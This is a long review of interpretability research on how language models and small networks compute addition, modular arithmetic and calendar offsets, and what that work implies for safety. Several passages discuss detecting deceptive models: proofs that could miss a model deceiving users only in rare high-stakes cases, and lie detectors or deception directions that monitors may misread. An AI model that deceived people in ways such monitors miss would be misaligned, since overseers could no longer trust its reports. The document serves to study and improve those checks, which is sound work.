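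Quirke and colleagues hoped that small verified networks could become trusted components of larger ones. They copied the weights of an accurate adder into a bigger network and trained it on 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. The bigger network learned both operations well and reused most of the inserted components. But training changed those components, and many of the heads that had added digits now subtracted them too. When the researchers kept restoring the original weights, accuracy fell.

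The 2024 version of the paper could not fully explain how the combined network chose between the operations, so it did not call that network known-good. Its verification applied to the adder before the extra training. Anyone who inserted a verified component into a language model and then trained the model further would have to verify the component again, with many more tasks competing for the same parts of the network.

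### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers who study language models often start without an explanation and use automated methods to propose one. To compare these methods fairly, they need cases where they already know what each method should find.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the correct circuit in each is known. One of the best methods for finding these circuits was ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. A faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about equally well. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, without performing every patch. Each transformer contains only one circuit, so a method that works on them may not work on a language model, though one that fails on them probably won't.

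*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison to real language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of its four tasks is arithmetic, with about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions on one- and two-digit numbers, in six wordings. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96 percent of the additions correctly, and GPT-2 Small got none right.

In these models, researchers know the right answer to every sum but not the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness:

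faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the gap between the logits of the original question's answer and an altered question's answer. m(circuit) is that gap when everything outside the circuit is patched with activity from the altered question. A score of 1 means the circuit produces the same gap as the whole model. The score is measured at many circuit sizes, so that a method can't rank highest just because a convenient size was chosen. Across the tasks, the best methods either estimated the effects of patches from gradients or trained a mask that selects which connections to keep.

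A second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. It learns a subspace of the model's activity where patches have the effect that a proposed algorithm predicts. The components found by sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw dimensions of the activity. This is a problem for safety work because DAS, unlike sparse autoencoders, requires researchers to name the quantity and predict its effect in advance. They can do this for a carried 1 but not yet for a hidden goal. DAS may also find the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, because it searches for patches that work.

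Other teams have since improved the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains in circuit finding from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects are unstable. Nonlinear methods, which are more flexible, did substantially better at finding stored quantities. But a more flexible method can also make more algorithms appear to fit, which makes Méloux and colleagues' finding about rival explanations more concerning.

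### From toy proofs to language models

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. The networks with such proofs are tiny. Yip and colleagues' transformer has roughly 200,000 weights, and their bound covers only its MLP. Gross and colleagues proved an overall accuracy for networks over 10,000 times smaller than GPT-2 Small, which is itself a very small language model by current standards.

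The main obstacle is noise. Gross and colleagues found one strong pattern in the table of attention scores, but the table is the product of several smaller matrices. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for all the small errors adding up in the worst possible way. That worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof no longer guarantees anything useful. This can happen in more places in a deeper network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors stay small in practice. If so, faster ways of writing proofs would not be enough, because no compact proof would exist. They suggest replacing worst-case certainty with estimates based on how errors typically combine, though these would not protect against an atypical case.

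Deception is also hard to define precisely enough for a proof. The method of Gross and colleagues works for any property that researchers can specify formally, together with a distribution of inputs. The task of finding the largest of four numbers can be specified in one line. Specifying deception would require a general definition, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot yet reliably label even individual examples of it.

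A bound on average behavior could also miss the cases that matter most. A proof of 99.99 percent accuracy would still hold for a five-digit adder that failed on every full-length carry, and it could hold for a model that deceived its users only in rare, high-stakes situations. To rule this out, researchers would have to describe those situations in advance and prove a separate bound for them.

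## How pretrained language models add numbers

The networks in the earlier sections learned arithmetic and little else. A pretrained language model learns addition while learning to predict text, and the components it uses for addition also serve many other tasks. Most of the conditions that made the modular-addition network easy to analyze no longer hold, so pretrained models are a harder test of the methods developed on small networks, and a more relevant one for safety.

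### Where the answer appears

The first causal studies looked for where in a model arithmetic happens. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched activity between questions with different numbers, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At the end of the prompt, patching had large effects in attention layers 11 to 18 and in the MLPs around layer 20. They then paired questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention layers mattered as much as before, but the effect of those MLPs fell sharply. Attention therefore seems to bring the two numbers to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs around layer 20 add information about the result.

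Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a simpler skill in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. A few attention heads pick out the start year, and the last four MLPs raise the probability of later years. This circuit kept 89.5 percent of the model's performance when the researchers replaced the activity on every other path with activity from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. They concluded that the mechanism lies between memorization and generalization.

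These studies did not explain how the MLPs add two numbers. Three teams have since proposed answers, but they disagree about whether the model follows an algorithm.

### Long waves for size, short waves for the last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.74 percent of the held-out questions correctly. They used the logit lens to follow the calculation. This method applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, giving the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom exact but often within 10 of the right one.

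A Fourier transform splits each component's contribution to the logits into waves. For 15 + 93, waves with long periods favor all the numbers near 108. Waves with short periods, mostly around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favor numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by the period. A wave with period 2 raises the logits of all even numbers, and one with period 10 raises those of all numbers ending in 8. Ordinary addition needs both kinds because, unlike modular addition, it does not wrap around. Long waves distinguish 108 from 8 or 98, which end in the same digit, while short waves distinguish it from close numbers such as 107.

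To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of the attention and MLP outputs, using a cutoff period of about 10. The table shows the accuracy after filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The researchers conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly works out remainders. The model's mistakes fit this division. With long waves removed from the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. With short waves removed from attention, it was off by less than 6. But the MLPs must also contribute to the remainders, because removing short waves from both kinds of component does far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

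The waves come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, it developed no short waves and reached only 94.4 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small reached only 54 percent from scratch, but 100 percent in all five runs when they gave it a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed.

The main weakness of this account is that the filtered model had been fine-tuned on addition. GPT-J and Phi-2 were only prompted with four examples, and the evidence for them is that similar waves appear in their logits and that most of their wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10 (93 percent for GPT-J and 73 percent for Phi-2).

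### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, worked with models that had no such fine-tuning. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the time. They proposed that each model stores a number a as

h(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

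Here h(a) is the vector in the residual stream at the number's position, and C is a fitted matrix that turns the nine values of B(a) into the 4,096 values of GPT-J's stream. The first value grows steadily with the number, and the other eight place it on four circles. With a single circle, the numbers would wind around a straight line like the thread of a screw, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix. For the number 37,

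B(37) = [37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68, 0.73]

If the model adds by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm, it adds the two numbers' positions on each circle and drops any complete turns. The table shows this for 37 + 45.

| Part of the helix | 37 | 45 | Sum, 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 45 | 82 |
| Period 2 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | 0 |
| Period 5 | 2/5 turn | 0 | 2/5 turn |
| Period 10 | 7/10 turn | 5/10 turn | 2/10 turn |
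| Period 100 | 37/100 turn | 45/100 turn | 82/100 turn |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula by patching. For example, they might run GPT-J on 52 + 45, replace the vector for 52 with the formula's vector for 37, and measure how much the logit of 82 rises. At the best layer, patching in the real vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 on average, and the formula's vector raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. A standard statistical summary of the vectors raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix's directions from the model's activity hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

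They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those from layer 19 on convert it into logits. About 1 percent of the neurons are enough to answer 80 percent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted formulas of linear and periodic terms, the model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance it had with the real values. Small networks allow a much closer match. In *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), the addition circuit of a two-layer transformer scores 99.94 percent on its own.

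The circles may help because a model's internal values are imprecise. A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly. But for sums below 100, adding along that line gives the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J gives it more than 80 percent of the time.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the MLPs turn the helices of a and b into the helix of a + b. This is a serious gap because that step distinguishes one algorithm from another. The Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues studied also place numbers on circles and produce waves in a + b, but they average the inputs instead of rotating them. Finding a helix before and after the calculation therefore does not show that the model rotates anything in between. The evidence is also weaker for Llama, where the helix of the sum had less influence on the answer, and Kantamneni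 and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the models must store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a very different conclusion about two of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, without fine-tuning. In the smaller Llama, they used patching to identify a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. When they fixed every other component at its average activation, the circuit preserved 96 percent of performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. In the later MLPs, 200 neurons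 per layer, about 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons, were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of neurons in a pretrained language model for every pair of numbers and found that many follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logits of 158, the right answer, and its neighbors. Other neurons fire when the first number is even or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they raise the logit of 158 the most. The researchers call this unordered collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

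A program matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule on the researchers' list. They then removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. In a second experiment, they used the numbers in a prompt to predict which neurons the model would rely on to answer it. Removing those neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

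Most answers stayed correct when the neurons for any one type of rule were disabled. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to overlap between rules and to neurons that fail to fire on some of the prompts they should cover. Their account explains the models' mistakes less well. The prompts a model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had suspected that errors occur when too few rules apply. The neurons' combined push toward the right answer was only slightly weaker on the prompts the model got wrong. The researchers chose the types of rule by eye and counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped with the rule's by more than 60 percent, so a matching neuron may do something else as well.

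They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that its heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of an earlier method being replaced. In grokking, by contrast, the rotation algorithm replaces memorized answers. They could have missed an abrupt change, though, because the earliest checkpoint they studied was the first at which the model did arithmetic well, and the checkpoints were 10,000 steps apart.

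### Whether the accounts conflict

The percentages don't show which account is correct because they measure different things. The 86 percent for the helix is about how a model stores one input. The 96 percent for the heuristics circuit shows that the researchers found the right components, but not what those components compute.

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires for even results is following a wave with period 2, and one that fires for results between 150 and 180 could be combining several long waves. The waves may be how a model stores numbers, and the heuristics may be the rules its neurons apply to them. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism.

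The accounts differ on whether one procedure handles every sum. If GPT-J adds by rotating one number by the other, a researcher who understands the rotation can predict its answer to an untested sum. But if it relies on a collection of rules, the researcher has to check which rules cover each case. This difference would also matter to someone auditing a more dangerous skill.

The removal experiments do not settle whether a model adds with separate rules or one procedure, because neurons that look like separate rules can be parts of one procedure. In small networks with constant attention, Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes one rectangle to the approximation of an integral. A researcher examining those neurons one by one might also have described them as a bag of rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for hours,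 days and months, which is some evidence for a shared procedure in that model.

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct to find the order in which the model carries out the steps of addition. The probes could detect the form of the expression, such as a + b or a + a, by about layer 14, even for longer numbers than they had been trained on. They could read carries and the sum with nearly perfect accuracy around layer 19, but the separate digits of the answer only after about layer 28. Under the logit lens, the correct answer most often first became the top prediction at layer 30.

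Yan takes this sequence as evidence that the model computes sums instead of recalling them. The sequence does not favor either account of the computation, since both a rotation spread over several MLPs and an accumulation of votes would make the answer easier to read with depth. It is also less orderly than it seems, because the probes for the sum had to choose among neighboring values such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. The last digit was therefore in effect readable around layer 19, well before the probe for separate digits could find it reliably. Without interventions, the probes also cannot establish which information the model uses.

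*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that waves in number embeddings are, on their own, weak evidence of any arithmetic. The researchers found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same text and used a probe to read a number's last digit from the embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older design without attention, even though the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

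Fu and colleagues proved that a strong wave with period 10 is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to read a number's last digit. Such a wave means that the average vector for numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending in 4. But if the vectors within each group are spread much more widely than the averages, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them.

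This also affects the progress measures discussed earlier. The periods are the same from one pretrained model to the next, unlike in small networks, so a researcher could monitor them from the start. But the waves would appear even in a model whose embeddings were useless for telling last digits apart. Fu et al. argue that researchers including Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. inferred too much from such waves. This criticism applies to the spectra in those two papers but not to their ablations, which show that the waves affect the answers.

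### Why models get sums wrong

When GPT-J answers an addition problem with a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 in more than 70 percent of cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the conversion of the helix into logits. The waves with period 10 also raise the logits of the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer, so the model needs a good estimate of the answer's size to rule them out. Forgotten carries do not seem to be the cause, since answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

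GPT-J reads a number such as 82 as one token, while Qwen3-4B reads and writes one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and most of its errors were off by one in a digit. The model writes from left to right and must work out carries in advance. Wen and colleagues describe what arrives from the right as a "carry potential":

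Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 555 + 448, the potential for the hundreds column is 9/10 + 13/100 = 1.03, so the carry is 1. The small networks of Quirke and colleagues dealt with such cases by marking a column as uncertain and resolving it later. Wen and colleagues propose that Qwen instead estimates Φ as a continuous quantity, with some random noise, and rounds it down. The chance of a wrong carry is then

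P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where d is the fractional part of Φ, σ is the size of the noise, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Errors should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they did. With σ at about 0.05, the formula explained 80 percent of the variation in the error rate. At that noise level, a potential of 1.03 leads to the wrong carry about 27 percent of the time, and a potential of 1.5 almost never does.

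Activity at the model's last layer forms ten clusters, one for each output digit, and each cluster is subdivided according to the size of the carry. Wrong answers mostly lie in the gaps between clusters. When Wen and colleagues shifted activity from one cluster toward the next, the output changed, and borderline cases needed a smaller shift. This supports their explanation of how errors arise but is weak evidence about how the model calculates, since the output digit is almost fixed by the last layer. They acknowledge that they have not located the circuit.

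Their picture also differs from a clock face, on which 9 and 0 are neighbors, because Qwen's clusters for 9 and 0 are far apart. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both warned that models that split numbers into digits might work differently. The best current reading is that waves, heuristics and noisy carries partly describe different levels of the same calculation and partly describe different models.

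The noise formula does not extend to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products. For two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula fit worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74). Carries are much larger in multiplication, reaching 17 in 99 × 99, and errors can arise in any of the partial products.

Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even) 92.7 percent of the time. Chance would give about 44 percent, since four of the nine wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. One would expect this if the model tracks a wave with period 2, which distinguishes odd from even, more reliably than the exact digit. But the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, and the study looked only at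 answers, without testing the internal explanation.

### Correcting sums and detecting falsehoods

Some of this work has helped improve models' arithmetic. GPT-2 Small's accuracy rose from 54 to 100 percent with fixed embeddings, which suggested that engineers could build Fourier features into a model directly. A 2025 follow-up by Zhou and others, cited by Fu and colleagues, found that hard-coding these features helps models learn arithmetic better.

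Probes that detect wrong answers are closer to what safety researchers need. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers, focusing on the first digit of the answer, where most of the model's errors occur. One probe read the digit the model was about to write and another read the correct digit, both with over 90 percent accuracy, even though the model was wrong on half of the examples. A detector reported an error when the two probes disagreed, and most versions of it were right more than 90 percent of the time.

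The same probes also correctly classified over 80 percent of the intermediate steps as right or wrong in word problems that needed only addition. When Sun and colleagues used the probes to choose which steps the model should redo, the model corrected up to 11 percent of its wrong steps without introducing errors into any correct ones.

One of their probes drew directly on earlier findings about circles. It projects the model's activity onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit:

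digit = 10 × angle / 2π

This probe needs only two learned directions, and on plain sums it matched more complex probes. But an ordinary classifier that assumed nothing about circles did equally well on those sums, and on the word problems it was better at predicting the answer the model was about to give (about 92 percent versus 85). Knowing the geometry allowed a smaller probe, but the detector did not depend on that knowledge.

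Wen and colleagues made more use of their theory, training one probe to read the sum of the current column and another to read the carry potential. They then replaced any output digit that was inconsistent with both. This raised digit accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 percent, fixing 30 percent of the wrong digits and leaving 98 percent of the right ones unchanged. Asking the model to redo flagged steps, as Sun and colleagues had done, fixed fewer than one in a thousand wrong digits. The correction method has little practical value for arithmetic itself, because a calculator would fix every digit. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use such tools for larger calculations.

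Both teams tested their probes on unintended errors, not on deliberately false answers. Sun and colleagues also drew on research on truthfulness. They cite earlier studies that used internal activity to detect hallucinations, and they interpret their own result in light of findings that models often encode a correct answer while giving a wrong one.

Their result is still relevant to deception, mainly as a warning about lie detectors that look for a true answer inside the model while it outputs a false one. In Gemma, probes could read the correct digit even when the model had simply made a mistake. Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. The two original numbers were already readable at layer 5, but the correct answer became readable only much later, so they think the probes more likely pick up partial, noisy information that the model fails to use.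 A detector that treated every such mismatch as deception would therefore misclassify these arithmetic errors as lies. To distinguish the two, researchers would need reliably labelled examples of deception, which they still lack.

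## Months and weekdays in Llama as a test of the small-model account

Counting months is addition modulo 12. Small networks do modular addition on circles, and language models also represent the months on a circle. A language model might therefore answer "six months after August" by starting at August and rotating half a turn. Calendar questions test the small-network account more directly than ordinary sums do, because their answers wrap around.

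### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles without specifying calendars in advance. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the components that point in similar directions, and plotted the activity each group reproduces. The days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did in another.

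Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also represents months and weekdays in circles, but it got only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, so the circles alone do not enable a model to do this arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the larger models use the circle. At the word for the day, they moved the part of the activity on the circle to another day's point and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity. They also found a circle for the answer in Mistral's later layers and suggested that models may be using something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

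The experiment isn't enough to support that suggestion. Moving the activity from Monday's point to Thursday's changes the day from which the model starts counting. That would change the answer regardless of whether the model rotates, looks the answer up in a table, or turns the day into a number and adds.

### August as the number 8

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on months, weekdays, hours of the 24-hour clock and ordinary sums. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 percent of month questions, 92 percent of weekday questions and 97 percent of hour questions.

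Llama's errors were the first sign that it might not add months by rotating around a circle. With rotation, counting four months from November should be no harder than counting from January. But on questions with offsets of up to two years, Llama answered all of them correctly when the count stayed within the year and only 55 percent when it passed December. Questions that pass December also tend to involve larger numbers, so the errors are not conclusive evidence against rotation.

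Feucht and colleagues next looked for the places where the model holds the starting month, the offset and the answer, using distributed alignment search, which learns the directions along which patches have the predicted effect. Suppose that certain directions in the model's activity hold the starting month. Copying the activity along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October. Each patch is

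h_new = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h is the activity on the original question, h′ is the activity on the other question, and the columns of R are the directions. Eight directions out of 4,096 were enough for months and weekdays.

On the calendar tasks, patches of the starting point and the offset at the last token worked 93 to 99 percent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could patch the answer instead. The answer to an ordinary sum appeared at the same place. Yet probes could not reliably find a calendar circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs.

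In the most informative experiment, the researchers gave Llama the prompt "6 + 8 =" and copied the activity in the directions that hold the answer into an unrelated month question. If Llama treats months as numbers, it should then answer February, because 14 is two more than 12. For months, this worked about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly, and for all three calendar tasks it worked at least 40 percent of the time.

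The researchers also patched in the other direction, copying activity from calendar questions into unrelated sums. Activity from "six months after August", for example, should have made the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never answered with a month. The researchers suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar questions never require a hundreds digit.

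Month questions whose totals are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after patching they produced different numbers. On a circle of twelve, 3 and 15 are the same point, so a model that had rotated around that circle would not have kept the two totals distinct. This result is therefore hard to reconcile with the original prediction.

Patching also helped locate the model's mistakes. For "twenty months after October", Llama has to compute 10 + 20 = 30 and convert 30 to June. Among month questions the model got wrong, 63 percent of patches into a sum still produced the correct total. In those cases, the model had added correctly but made an error when converting the total to a month.

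### Circles of 2, 5 and 10

Llama does the addition with the same circles it uses for ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on sums to read waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the same probes revealed circles in the model's activity on calendar questions. The table shows the positions for six months after August, with the circle of twelve for comparison.

| Period | August (8) | Six | Result |
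|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 (predicted, but not used here) | 8 | 6 | 2 (February) |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so 14 has the same position on these circles as 4, which would mean April. As in ordinary addition, waves with longer periods are needed to distinguish the two.

The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer-18 MLP. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with one period, and its output goes mainly to the circle with that period. To test these neurons, the researchers switched off either them or all the others in that MLP. The table gives the accuracy for offsets of up to one cycle and for sums of numbers up to 100. The unmodified model did slightly worse on hours here than in the first test.

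| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. But accuracy stayed well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answers.

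The neurons also suggest how the model combines two numbers, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two quantities that it computes from its input. On hour questions, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the offset. The researchers hypothesize that this helps the model combine the two. The outputs of all the neurons with the same period then add up to an arrow that points to roughly the right place on the circle for that period. The modular-addition network similarly has a separate group of neurons for each frequency.

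### Gaps in the Llama account

Feucht and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model. They set the waves to the angles for a chosen total, such as 6, and checked whether Llama then answered June. On average it did, but only after they scaled the waves up to ten times their normal size. Steering worked for most targets on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January".

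*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, says that "the proof is in the steering", but a footnote calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The evidence fits the footnote better. Steering amplifies the waves, and such a large change could act through a pathway that is dormant at normal strength, as Makelov and colleagues warned. Patching between tasks and switching off neurons are better evidence because neither amplifies the waves.

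Weekdays fit the account less well than months, perhaps because they have no standard numbering. With Monday as 1, patches from weekday questions into sums gave totals 4 too high, so the researchers counted Monday as 5. For steering, they got the most consistent results with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they do not understand the numbering. Because they chose the numbering after seeing the results, the weekday patches are weaker evidence than the month patches, although the neuron tests do not depend on any numbering.

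The study covers only one model and questions that count forward, and it does not explain how Llama converts a sum of 14 into February. Mistral or a larger Llama might use another method.

The calendar circle does affect Llama's answers at a later layer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activity at layer 28 along a curve through the seven days. The model's preferred answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas moving the activity in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbors. Layer 28 is ten layers after the addition, when the model already has an answer and is preparing to output it.

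### Shared waves and different structure

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu et al., April 2026) shows that a Fourier transform can find a strong period-10 wave in number embeddings even when a simple probe cannot recover the last digit from them. This is a more general reason not to infer a model's computation from the shape of its representations.

A simplified version of a construction from their proof shows how this can happen. Write each number from 0 to 99 as a last digit r and a tens digit m, and store it as a single value:

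e = A × r + B × m

With A = 1 and B = 0.01, numbers that end in 7 have values between 7.00 and 7.09, and a probe can easily pick them out. Raising B to 1 gives 37, 46, 55 and 64 the same value, 10, so no probe can tell their last digits apart. In both cases, the average value for numbers ending in 7 is exactly 1 higher than for numbers ending in 6. The strength of the period-10 wave depends only on differences between such averages, so it is also the same in both cases.

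Fu and colleagues then altered the training text of a 300-million-parameter transformer to find out where the waves and the readable digits come from. The table shows how well a probe could read a number's last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
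| Sequences cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random, with overall frequencies kept | about 0 |

The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in all six cases, even the last, where the text contained no information about numbers except how common each one is. But a model needs to see numbers in meaningful contexts before its embeddings separate the last digits. Architecture also matters, since the LSTM that had strong waves but failed the probe test learned separable digits once the researchers added residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

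The periods seem to come from the way people write numbers. In models trained only on multi-digit addition, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the numbers were in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 when they were in base 15. In the models trained on ordinary text, probe accuracy was near chance for remainders after division by 7. This helps explain why Llama would count months with decimal circles, since it could reuse what it had learned for numbers.

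Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on long addition. The one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. The two models also differed in other ways, so separable digits may not fully explain the gap.

### A deception direction that the model does not use

Research on small networks did help with the Llama study. Goodfire writes that the team would not have discovered the mechanism without earlier work on Fourier features, and the waves and groups of neurons turned out to be real parts of the computation. But it would have been wrong to infer from the arrangement of months on a circle of twelve that the model adds them on that circle.

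Safety researchers could make the same mistake with a deception detector. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) points out that much work on steering and alignment assumes a concept corresponds to a stable direction in a model's activity. Suppose a team subtracts a model's average activity on honest answers from its average on deceptive ones, and the resulting direction separates new examples well. The team might conclude that the model uses this direction to deceive, and that removing it would make the model honest.

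The weekday circle is a case where such a conclusion fails. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly toward Monday on Mistral's circle and "very late on Tuesday" slightly toward Wednesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shift in Llama 3.1 8B. The shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

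They then tested whether the model uses the shift. Given "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Llama predicts an hour. Moving the activity up to halfway toward the next or previous day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle, which also separates early from late, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Someone monitoring time of day on the circle would have seen a real pattern that had almost no effect on the model's answer.

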